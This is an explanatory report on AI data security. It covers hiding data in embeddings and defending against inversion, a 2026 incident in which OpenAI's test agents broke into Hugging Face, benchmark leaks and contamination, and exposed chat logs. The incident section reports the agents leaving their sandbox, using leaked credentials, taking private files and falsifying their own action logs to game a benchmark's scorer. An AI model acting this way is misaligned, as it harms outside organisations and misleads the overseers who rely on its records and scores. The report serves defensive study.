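where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. With one bit per pair, an embedding of 3,072 numbers could hold 1,536 bits, or 192 bytes, which is plenty for a name and a bank account number. The practical limit is well below this maximum, because larger changes spoil the search results or become easier to detect.

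Wanger tested several ways of changing embeddings on 68 chunks of invented company documents. He trained two standard anomaly detectors on 27 unchanged embeddings and tested them on the other 41, in both original and altered forms. The table shows results for one of them, a one-class SVM. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random altered embedding as more anomalous than a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

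| Change | Cosine with the original | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| Weak random noise | 0.964 | 0.80 |
| Moderate random noise | 0.874 | 1.00 |
| Adding the same numbers to every embedding | 0.527 | 1.00 |

The detectors caught changes that moved the embeddings far from the originals but missed small rotations. They missed small rotations again in a larger test with more than 26,000 chunks and several embedding models. However, a small rotation can hide only a little data without being detected. The detectors' AUC rose to about 0.92 with a hidden message of 256 bytes and to at least 0.99 with 512 bytes. Compressing each number in the embeddings to one byte, as some databases do, left the alterations almost intact.

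An employee who can read the backup could also copy all of it. Wanger replies that a large unusual transfer attracts attention, while a few altered embeddings look like normal activity. This is a fair answer for a company that monitors its network closely, but at other companies the employee would probably just copy the backup.

Wanger also surveyed the documentation of seven vector databases and search libraries: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. The first five offer logins and encrypted connections, and pgvector inherits these from the database it extends. None of the seven has a built-in way to detect altered embeddings, flag abnormal new ones, or verify where an embedding came from, but customers can add such checks themselves.

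Wanger's proposed remedy, VectorPin, signs each embedding. The signed record contains hashes of the source text and the embedding, along with the name of the embedding model. If someone later rotates even one pair of coordinates, the embedding no longer matches its hash. Checking the hash catches the small rotations that the detectors missed, and it would also reveal an embedding that someone had swapped to make a chunk appear in more searches.

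As with signed training files, a signature proves only that the embedding hasn't changed since it was signed. Wanger's imagined employee can write to the indexing software, so the company has to sign each embedding as soon as the model produces it, in a program the employee can't alter. Otherwise the employee can hide the message before signing and get a valid signature for the altered embedding. Signing also doesn't prevent inversion, because a thief can reconstruct text from a signed embedding as easily as from an unsigned one.

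### Defences against inversion

A defence has to make embeddings less useful to a thief while keeping them useful for search. This is difficult because text recovery and search depend on the same information. The table compares the main options.

| Defence | Protection | Effect on search quality |
|---|---|---|
| Light random noise | Strong against ordinary vec2text, much weaker if the attacker removes noise first | About 2% lower |
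| Secret scaling | Almost none | None |
| Secret rotation | Stops direct use of vec2text, but an attacker may work out the rotation | None |
| Encrypted search | Can be strong, but depends on what the method still reveals | Varies, with extra computation |
| Same access rules as for the source text | Keeps unauthorised people out, but doesn't help after a theft | None for authorised users |

Adding noise to embeddings can make their text much harder to recover with little loss in search quality, but the useful range is narrow. Morris and colleagues added a random number to each coordinate of GTR-base embeddings. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, a common measure of search quality fell only from 0.302 to 0.296. The BLEU score of the reconstructions, which measures matching runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 80 to 10. A tenth of that noise lowered BLEU only to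 72, and ten times as much made search stop working. The researchers also warned that an attacker might adapt to the noise.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, built such an attack. They first explain why vec2text does badly on noisy embeddings. They assume that the attacker's guesses pass through the same system and also come back with noise. For an embedding with d = 768 numbers and noise of σ = 0.01, the noise has a typical length of

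σ√d = 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28

The difference between the stolen embedding and the guess's embedding contains the noise from both, which has a typical combined length of √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39. As the guess gets closer to the original text, the true difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the corrections end up following the noise.

Their attacker therefore trains a network, h, to remove noise before vec2text starts. Normally this training would require clean embeddings for comparison. The researchers instead use a known formula that estimates the network's squared error from a noisy embedding y alone:

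|h(y) − y|² + 2σ² × div h(y) − dσ²

Here div h(y) is the sum of each output number's rate of change with respect to the matching input number. If a network returns every embedding unchanged, the first term is 0 and div h(y) is d, so the estimate is 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², the average squared error of an embedding with the noise left in. Training lowers the estimate, and on average this also lowers the true error.

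Removing noise first raised the BLEU score on GTR-base from 19 to 49 and word overlap from 58% to 77%, compared with 63 and 87% for embeddings without noise. The attack still reached a BLEU score of 40 when the noise was twice as strong. A thief with an insurer's embeddings may have an even easier task, because if the insurer adds noise to embeddings from a public model, the thief can get clean embeddings from the same model and use them to train the network directly.

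*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes adding noise that varies by direction, to hide sensitive concepts while disturbing the rest of the embedding less. Noise can also provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but *SHARD* (2026), which compares several defences, rates the resulting loss of usefulness as high.

**Secret transformations.** Multiplying every embedding by the same secret number doesn't change the cosines between them, so search works as before. But *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each embedding back to length 1. For example, if the secret number is 7, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (4.2, 5.6), which has length 7. Dividing by 7 gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

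A secret rotation also preserves every cosine and is harder to undo. To a thief, the rotated embeddings look like the output of an unknown model, but vec2vec and mini-vec2vec solve this kind of problem. A thief who knows the texts behind enough of the embeddings, about 1,536 for OpenAI's smaller model, could calculate the rotation directly. *SHARD* proposes a more complicated secret transformation designed to resist such matching, but explicitly does not claim end-to-end privacy.

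**Encrypted search.** Some forms of encryption let a computer multiply and add numbers without decrypting them. Those are the only operations needed to compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings of length 1, so a server can compare embeddings it can't read. But each comparison takes much more computation than it would without encryption, and faster methods tend to reveal more about what someone is searching for.

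*Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) combines encryption with randomised codes to make private search practical for large collections. The method formally guarantees that the user's query is protected from the owner of the collection, although the owner still sees a set of candidate documents. For the insurer, this would hide an officer's question from whoever runs the search, but it would not protect claim letters from someone who steals the owner's index.

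**Access control.** Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the same access rules and retention periods as the texts they came from. For the insurer, this means filtering searches by permission and deleting a letter's embeddings along with the letter. These measures don't reduce search quality, and they don't depend on how good inversion becomes. They should come first, with noise or encryption added where someone outside the company has to handle the embeddings.

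### When the text is stored beside the embeddings

An attacker who reaches the embeddings often doesn't need inversion, because the original text is stored with them. Wanger describes this as the normal design, and the insurer's index works this way. Someone who copies the whole index can read the claim letter directly.

Some systems store embeddings separately from the text. Morris and colleagues describe companies that send only embeddings to an outside search service. The service returns the number of the matching document, and the company looks up the text on its own computers. The service, or anyone who breaks into it, has only the embeddings, but inversion can reveal the text the company meant to withhold. Inversion can also reveal text that a company has encrypted with a separate key, or deleted without deleting the embeddings. Embeddings can also leak without the text, from a cache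 or in transit between programs.

Moving the text to a separate store with its own password is worthwhile mainly for long chunks, because a thief with only the embeddings could still recover many short questions and notes.

A vector database left open on the internet would usually expose the text as well as the embeddings, so the open connection is a more pressing concern than inversion. These studies assume the attacker already has the embeddings, and they don't count how many vector databases are open. The owner of an open database may also struggle to find out who has read it. In Wanger's survey, Chroma had no access log, and Qdrant and Milvus did not keep a full one by default.

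## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face in search of benchmark answers

A benchmark, an evaluation set that many developers use to compare models, no longer gives reliable scores once its answers have leaked. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they looked for material about the benchmark. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, now publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

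### How ExploitGym checks an answer

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, an AI agent receives the vulnerable program and an input that triggers the fault, and must turn that input into a working attack. To prove success, the agent submits a secret value called a flag, which it should be able to read only by running code without permission.

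This design makes a stolen answer key less useful than for most tests. The software generates a new flag for each target every time, so old flags are useless. There is also no complete set of worked solutions, because many of the attacks are so difficult that nobody has written them.

When an agent captures a correct flag, a second AI agent judges the result by reading the log of everything the first agent did. The judge rejects the result if the first agent used a different vulnerability or copied a published attack. This check reduced GPT-5.5's score from 210 captured flags, or 23% of the total, to 120 successes, or 13%.

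According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, ExploitGym's makers estimate that only 60–70% of its tasks can be solved in the standard set-up. If they are right, GPT-5.5 solved about a fifth of the solvable tasks.

### What the models were looking for

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face also concluded that the models had broken in to steal solutions.

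Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and came to a different view, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. By then, the agents could already produce the flag for any task without solving it as intended. They still needed the scorer to accept the flag as legitimately obtained, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

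The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions. ExploitGym's two judges are accurate when the log is genuine. On 58 runs labelled by human experts, one judge matched the experts' labels every time and the other on 56. But even an accurate judge can reach the wrong verdict from a falsified log, so the tester needs to record an agent's actions in a store that the agent can't write to.

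### The data they reached

Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload, and the agents got in by uploading datasets that made the servers return confidential files and later run commands. Unlike poisoned training documents, these datasets took effect as soon as a server opened them. The agents could upload them from Hugging Face accounts whose credentials other people had left in public, including 14 that one agent found in a public dataset.

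The table combines the accounts of Hugging Face and OpenAI, and some of the items may overlap.

| Type of data | What the agents reached |
|---|---|
| Customers' datasets | Five, with names and files that suggest a link to ExploitGym or an older benchmark, CyberGym |
| Private CyberGym files | One of 16 MB and one of 731 MB |
| A dataset for evaluating models | Ten protected rows |
| Hugging Face's source code | Four private repositories |
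| Hugging Face's credentials | Keys to cloud services, the internal network, code repositories and staff messaging |
| Hugging Face's internal records | One database, and metadata about searches of datasets |

*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. Agents have to trigger each vulnerability but do not have to carry out a full attack. Wang and colleagues used CyberGym as their main source for ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs. A leak from CyberGym can therefore reveal information about ExploitGym even if nobody accesses ExploitGym's own files.

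Many copies of CyberGym exist because developers set up their own to test their models. Jingxuan He, who helped create both benchmarks, said in an interview in The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) that whoever set up one of these copies had left it open to anyone on the internet. The agents used that copy as a base for the attack.

The agents also made new copies of a private test file. They encrypted the 16 MB file, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public Hugging Face dataset. Anyone could then have downloaded the parts, but they could not have read the file without the key.

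Dubach (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the figure of five datasets covers only customers' content and understates how far the agents got. One of the internal secrets they read contained 136 keys. They could also change some of Hugging Face's source code, but the company found no unauthorised change in any software it released.

### How Hugging Face used logs to reconstruct the attack

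Hugging Face detected the break-in with a system that uses a language model to pick out real warnings from its daily security alerts. While stopping the attack, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside server the agents were working from and matched them with Hugging Face's own records of the same events. The company's corrected summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

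Reading so many entries by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face had AI agents do it in hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs from reaching an inference provider. Similarly, if the insurer sent its trace logs to an outside model for analysis, the policyholder's bank details would go with them.

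Stored data also showed that OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an attacker had taken them.

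The reconstruction covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so its finding that nobody copied data in bulk from the internal database does not prove that nobody did. An organisation that deletes its logs after a few days, or never records who reads a dataset, can be even less sure whether an intruder copied its data.

Hugging Face has corrected its account several times. On 16 July, it reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. A detailed timeline followed in late July. The company later made three changes to it:

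- **The datasets.** Earlier wording implied that the five datasets held the answers. The corrected version claims only that their names and files suggest a connection to the two benchmarks.
- **The duration.** The recovered activity lasted about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside Hugging Face's systems.
- **The benchmark's makers.** ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the outside server labelled "CyberGym".

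It is uncertain whether the agents obtained any usable solutions, so nobody can say which benchmark tasks, if any, the break-in compromised. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on 20 July.

### What leaked answers do to a score

Suppose a test has 500 questions, 50 of them have leaked, and a model can truly solve 60%. It answers all 50 leaked questions from the leak and solves 60% of the other 450, which is 270. Its score is 320 out of 500, or 64%. In general, if s is the model's true success rate and f is the share of questions that have leaked, then

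score = s + f × (1 − s)

Leaking a fraction f of the answers adds f × (1 − s) to the score of a model that would otherwise score s, so weak models gain the most. If a tenth of the answers leak, a model that can solve 20% of the questions scores 28%, while one that can solve 90% scores 91%. The leak therefore makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

A tester who knew f could reverse the formula and recover the true rate, but usually nobody knows f. If f could be anything from 0 to 20%, a score of 64% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 55% to 64%. The formula also assumes that the model uses every leaked answer, which the tester can't confirm either.

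The score alone may not reveal the problem. With 500 questions, chance gives a 60% score a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points, so a rise of 4 points could easily be luck. Adding more questions reduces the effect of luck, but it does not reduce the effect of the leak if the same share of the new questions has leaked.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that test results inform the company's decisions about safety and model releases. A developer might, for example, require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 62% on a hacking test. If a model passes that threshold only because the answers leaked, the developer delays the release unnecessarily. Leaked answers are more dangerous on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because they make an unsafe model look safe.

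### Test questions in the training data

Answers can also reach a model without any break-in. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI helped to select the problems in 2024, and developers then used the benchmark to advertise new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

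One issue was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used another name.

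The other reason was contamination, meaning that test material had entered the models' training data. The problems and the programmers' original fixes were public on GitHub, where AI companies collect much of their training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three reproduced an original fix or exact details of a problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

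GPT-5 was given the correct fixes and could have revealed them in its questions. OpenAI therefore had another model check the strongest cases for such hints, and staff reviewed those cases by hand. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

Memory helps most on the faulty problems. A good programmer can't guess the name of a function that the problem doesn't mention, but a model that remembers the original fix may already know it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning the version of the software in which the required setting first appeared. If all 31 successes came from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The real effect could be smaller if some were lucky guesses, or larger if the model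 also remembered answers to easier problems.

Outside opinion agrees at least that the benchmark has problems. The research organisation Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" in its public list of benchmarks.

### Protections for questions and answers

Nobody seems to have measured how much the common protections reduce leaks, but we can still consider whether each would have helped against the agents at Hugging Face or the contamination of SWE-bench Verified.

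A private question set never appears on the public web, so a crawler can't collect it. Keeping the questions private would have prevented most of the contamination of SWE-bench Verified if people had written the problems specially for the test. But the original code and fixes were already on GitHub, so keeping the list of 500 problems secret would not have been enough. OpenAI now favours privately written tests such as GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources.

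The privacy setting did not protect the CyberGym files on Hugging Face, because the agents had broken into the service that enforced it. Even without a break-in, the owner of private questions has to send every one of them to a commercial model to test it, and the provider may log them unless it has promised zero data retention. The owner should withhold the answers either way, since the model doesn't need them to take the test.

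Encryption is useful even when the questions have to be public. OpenAI recommends protecting published test files with a password. A crawler that saves such a file collects meaningless characters, so a model trained on them learns nothing about the answers. This protects against accidental contamination even if the password is on the same web page, because ordinary crawlers don't decrypt files.

Encryption protects much less against an agent that is looking for the answers. The agent can read the password on the page and decrypt the file, so the owner has to keep the key in a separate system. The grading software has to decrypt the answers, and if it writes them to a trace log, anyone who can read the log can read the answers without the key.

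For some tests, the grader can store a hash of each answer instead of the answer itself, then hash the model's response and check whether the two match. This protects an answer such as a long random password, but not the answer to a multiple-choice question. Someone who steals the hashes can hash all four options and see which one matches, unless the grader mixes a secret key into each hash.

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique run of characters that a benchmark's makers put in every test file. Developers search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. The string can also reveal that this filtering failed, because a model that can complete it from the first few characters has almost certainly trained on a marked document.

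Marker strings work only if developers look for them and people copy them along with the questions, and they do not prevent theft. A marker at the top of a file is lost when someone pastes a single question into a forum, so it is safer to put one in every question. Markers would not have kept the answers to SWE-bench Verified out of training data, because the fixes on GitHub were older than the benchmark and had no marker. Removing all 12 projects from the training data would have excluded a lot of useful code.

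Another option is to have a separate organisation hold the answers and score the model's responses for the developer. If the Hugging Face datasets had contained only questions, stealing them would have revealed no solutions. But the agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked, so the organisation would also need to keep the scoring software, and it would then become the obvious target.

Scores can also reveal answers. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions and the organisation returns the exact number of correct answers. A developer could submit one set of responses, then change one response at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. About 500 submissions would reveal every answer. The organisation can prevent this by limiting submissions and rounding the scores.

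Replacing used questions limits how long a leak can inflate scores. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the original questions leak every three months. After three years without replacements, 24% have leaked, and a model that would otherwise score 60% scores almost 70%. If the owner instead replaces the oldest quarter of the questions every three months, then just after each replacement, 0%, 2%, 4% and 6% of the questions in the four groups have leaked. The average is 3%, which adds only 1.2 points to the score.

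If new questions concern events after a model's training data ends, the model also can't have memorised reports of those events during training. Wang and colleagues describe how GPT-5.4 solved a browser task based on a vulnerability reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the benchmark's owner has to run older models again on the new set to compare models fairly. This is impossible if a company has withdrawn the older models.

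### What secrecy costs

Reviewers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems, tests and original fixes. In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. It later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and found similar faults. Software agents supervised by researchers judged 200 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

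By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. That was more than the number of sound tasks, so at least 56 of each model's passes must have been on broken tasks by the lower count, and at least 105 by the higher. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. If the benchmark had been secret, outsiders would have seen the 80.3% score but couldn't have discovered that it included passes on broken tasks.

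Faulty questions can distort a score more than leaked ones. Suppose every correct answer fails on 82 of 500 questions, the number of faulty questions OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. A model that can solve 60% of the questions then passes 60% of the remaining 418 and scores about 50%. It loses about 10 points, whereas the leak of 50 questions added 4. A secret test that nobody has checked for faults can therefore be less accurate than a public one that has leaked a little. However, faulty questions tend to lower every model's score, so they affect rankings less than a leak that helps only one model.

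A test's owner can allow some outside checking without publishing the whole test. The owner can publish each question after retiring it so that outsiders can look for faults, although by then the question will already have counted towards decisions. The owner can also publish a hash of the secret set before testing begins. Anyone who later receives the set can use the hash to confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results, but not to judge whether the questions were good.

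Independent reviewers can check the current questions under a promise of confidentiality, but this creates new copies. If 20 reviewers each have a 1% chance of leaking the set, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The owner can reduce this risk by having reviewers work on the owner's computers without download access and by giving each reviewer only part of the set.

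## Chat logs left open on the internet

Hugging Face needed detailed logs to work out what the agents had done, but the logs also contained credentials that no outside company should see. Ordinary assistants' trace logs contain sensitive data too, and several companies have left such logs publicly readable on the internet.

### One entry in a trace log

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for recording what software does. Its guide for AI systems, *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, has fields for the messages sent to a model, any tool use, the response and a conversation identifier. The table shows an invented entry for the insurer's assistant that roughly follows this format. The insurer has added the officer's account identifier.

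| Part of the entry | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time and conversation | 14 May, 10:42, conversation 8812 | The assistant's software |
| Account identifier | claims-officer-217 | The login system |
| User's words | "Claim 4471. She was in hospital when the kitchen flooded. When do we pay her?" | The officer |
| Retrieved letter | "Please pay into account 00012345. You can reach me at 14 Lake Road or on 555-0142." | Document storage, through the index |
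| Tool call | payment_status, claim=4471, key=EXAMPLE-KEY | The assistant's software |
| Tool result | 84,000 rupees, due 18 May | The payment system |
| Response | "We will pay her 84,000 rupees on 18 May." | The model |

Each source has only part of this information. The letter doesn't give the date of the payment, the payment system doesn't hold the letter, and the hospital stay may be recorded nowhere else. A fraudster with this entry could phone the policyholder on 17 May, quote the claim number and the exact sum, and ask her to "confirm" a password. The key is also dangerous because it may give access to the payment status of every other claim. A careful programmer would keep the key out of the logged part of the request.

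The search has also picked out the relevant passages, so a thief doesn't have to read the whole claim file. But the log covers only claims that somebody has asked about, while document storage covers all of them.

Logs also repeat themselves. Each prompt includes the conversation so far, so a log of complete prompts stores the first question again every time. For a conversation with n questions, the number of stored copies is

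n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2

or 55 copies for ten questions. If the software keeps retrieved text in the conversation, the policyholder's bank account number may be in all ten entries, and the insurer has to remove it from each one.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, the security firm Wiz looked for weaknesses in the company's public systems and within minutes found a database that required no password. Wiz had found about 30 DeepSeek addresses on the internet, most of which looked harmless. Two accepted connections on unusual network ports, which led to the database.

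The database ran on ClickHouse, which companies often use to store logs. Visitors could type commands into a web browser, and one short command listed all the tables. A table called log_stream held more than a million entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included chat history, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services, all in plain text. A single request can produce several log entries, so a million entries doesn't mean a million conversations.

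An outsider had full control of the database, which normally includes being able to change or delete entries. Depending on the settings, they might also have been able to use a command to read other files on the server, including passwords, but Wiz didn't try this.

Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reports that Wiz wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Wiz got no reply, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Satter's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says* quotes Wiz's Ami Luttwak as saying DeepSeek took less than an hour.

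How long the database had been open matters more, but is unknown. Luttwak told reporters that it was so easy to find that Wiz probably wasn't the first to do so, according to The Jerusalem Post. That is a reasonable guess, but Wiz offered no evidence that anyone else had accessed it.

### 302.ai's open storage bucket

302.ai resells access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that anyone could read a storage bucket that 302.ai kept in Microsoft's cloud. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) and Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) both give the total as 17.6 million files. Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure in its headline. The reason for the difference is unclear.

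Images, video and audio took up about 22.3 of the 22.7 terabytes. There were also more than 144,000 chat logs, which made up less than 1% of the files but are probably the most revealing part. They contained users' prompts, the responses, the model used, the time and the cost. Some included dates of birth, home addresses and contact details, which users had probably typed themselves. About 26,000 ZIP files held conversation summaries and documents users had attached.

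Some logs came from a customer-support chatbot run by a maker of sex dolls. Its customers had chosen to write to that company, but many had probably never heard of 302.ai. The leak did not involve the model providers' own systems, although those can leak prompts too. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that outsiders used credentials researchers had planted in prompts.

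302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had copied anything. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because an outside researcher usually can't see who else has downloaded a file.

DeepSeek's exposed database contained keys and accepted commands, so an intruder might have used it to get further into the company's systems. The reported danger at 302.ai was mainly to the people and businesses whose conversations and files it stored.

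### Public runtime logs on model-hosting platforms

Developers can also expose logs without running a server. Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope host small AI applications, such as chatbots and image generators, that anyone can try in a browser. Each application produces a runtime log, a record of whatever it prints while running. Developers often add commands that print prompts and settings while debugging and leave them in place, so this data can end up in the runtime log even though, unlike a trace log, it isn't meant to record every request in full.

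Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, collected 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, 938,602 of them from Hugging Face. They found that any Hugging Face user could read the runtime log of any public application on the site. The website showed the log button only to the application's developer, but a public interface issued access tokens to anyone who asked, and these tokens opened the logs. Replicate's logs were also public, but a reader needed a random 26-character identifier and could not list these identifiers. ModelScope limited its logs to administrators.

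The researchers then used a program to search the applications' code for places where private data flowed into a log.

| What the code appeared to log | Applications flagged |
|---|---|
| Developers' secrets, such as API keys | 936 |
| Users' input of any kind | 9,372 |
| Prompts to a language model | 5,755 |
| Addresses of users' images, videos or datasets | 1,068 |
| Users' own keys or other credentials | 138 |
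| Users' medical information | 62 |

The last four rows are categories of user input, which a language model assigned from the names and labels of input fields. The 62 medical applications are therefore ones that asked for medical information and appeared to log it, and nobody counted how many patients had used them.

The figure of 936 greatly overstates the number of real leaks. The researchers checked 500 of these applications by hand and confirmed leaks in 94, or 18.8%. At that rate, about 176 of the 936 would have real leaks. Many of the false alarms came from applications that logged only the first few characters of a key, or logged it only after an error. The program also missed some leaks, including two in a sample of 100 risky applications that it hadn't flagged. The researchers did not publish a similar error rate for users' input, so the 9,372 are best treated as suspected cases.

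Many common web servers log the full address of every request by default, which can cause leaks that developers didn't intend. When an application is private or in development mode, Hugging Face puts an access token in that address, so the token ends up in the log. Of 1,807 public applications in development mode, 15 leaked tokens that would let a reader of the log change the application's code. Hugging Face's own training tool, AutoTrain, used one of these web servers with the default setting, and developers had made 32,678 public copies of the tool.

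Hugging Face had fixed several other flaws that the researchers reported, but the logs were still public when they wrote the paper.

### Recording less and removing secrets

A password would have protected DeepSeek's database, and a private setting would have protected 302.ai's bucket. But people will sometimes get these settings wrong, so the most effective remedies are those that still work when anyone can read the log.

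The best of these is to record less. In OpenTelemetry's current format, message text is optional and off by default, with a warning that it is likely to contain personal data. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required only that developers be able to turn recording off. Without the text, the invented entry still contains the time, the conversation number and the name of the tool. That is enough to investigate slow responses and many errors, but not wrong answers.

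The insurer can also log a reference to the letter instead of its text. An engineer who needs the text then has to open it in document storage, which checks her permissions. If the letter may change, the log can include a hash of the retrieved chunk so she can tell whether she is reading the version the model received.

Another option is to record the full text of only a sample of requests. With a 1% sample, a leak reveals about 1% as much text. A fault that affects 200 requests still has a

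1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. But if one policyholder complains about one answer, there is a 99% chance that the insurer has no record of it.

The next most effective remedy is redaction, which means removing keys and personal data from a log entry. The software should do this before it writes the entry, because backups and other tools may copy the log within seconds. Keys are easier to redact than personal data, because the insurer knows its own keys and can search for those exact strings. GitHub's system for automated builds hides registered secrets this way. Hugging Face hid only its own tokens, which begin with "hf_", so a developer's OpenAI key stayed visible.

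Names and medical details have no fixed form, so a filter can't identify them with certainty. If it catches 95% of them and an entry contains four, the chance of removing all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, assuming independent misses. The insurer can do better for details already on file. When an officer asks about claim 4471, the software can look up the policyholder's name, phone number and bank account and remove exactly those.

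Engineers may still need to see that two log entries concern the same person. The software can replace each phone number with a hash, but it has to mix in a secret key. Without a key in the hash, a computer that tries a billion numbers a second could test all 10 billion ten-digit numbers in ten seconds and find the original. The company must store the key somewhere other than the log.

### Limiting who can read a log and for how long

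Access rules rank next in effectiveness because they fail if somebody misconfigures them. A login alone is a weak rule. Anyone with a Gmail account could log in to the toy company Bondu's web console and read more than 50,000 chats between children and its stuffed animals, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. 404 Media reports that a researcher could also make himself an "authenticated" user of the app Chat & Ask AI and gain access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. He then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*.

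The insurer should therefore separate duties. Engineers who keep the assistant running can see times and error codes, while a few investigators can read the text and must give a reason each time. Someone outside that group checks the record of who read what. If the text is encrypted and only the investigators have the key, the database's administrators can't read it either.

Deleting entries sooner limits what a thief can take in one visit. If the insurer uses the assistant equally every day, a log that keeps 14 days of entries contains 3.5% as many as one that keeps 400. But suppose a log keeps entries for r days and stays open for e days. A thief who copies it once gets r days of entries, while one who returns regularly gets

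r + e

days. The app maker Vyro AI kept only several days of logs, but search engines had listed its open database as early as February 2025 and it may have stayed open for months, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*. Someone could have collected months of prompts from it. A court can also order a company to keep logs that it would otherwise delete.

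Alerts on bulk reads are the weakest of these remedies because they work only after someone has started copying. If an investigator normally reads 50 entries a day, an alert at 500 would catch someone trying to download a million. But a thief who took 499 a day could collect almost 15,000 in a month without triggering it. An automatic block at the same limit is better because nobody may be watching for alerts at night.

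### What investigators lose without full logs

A company that logs too little may be unable to tell what an intruder did. In 2024 the security firm Permiso investigated several organisations whose stolen AWS keys had given outsiders access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that none of the organisations had turned on full logging. The default logs left out prompts and responses, so the organisations could not see what the intruders had used the models for. Permiso then deliberately leaked a key of its own with full logging on, and within minutes somebody was using it to run a sex-chat service.

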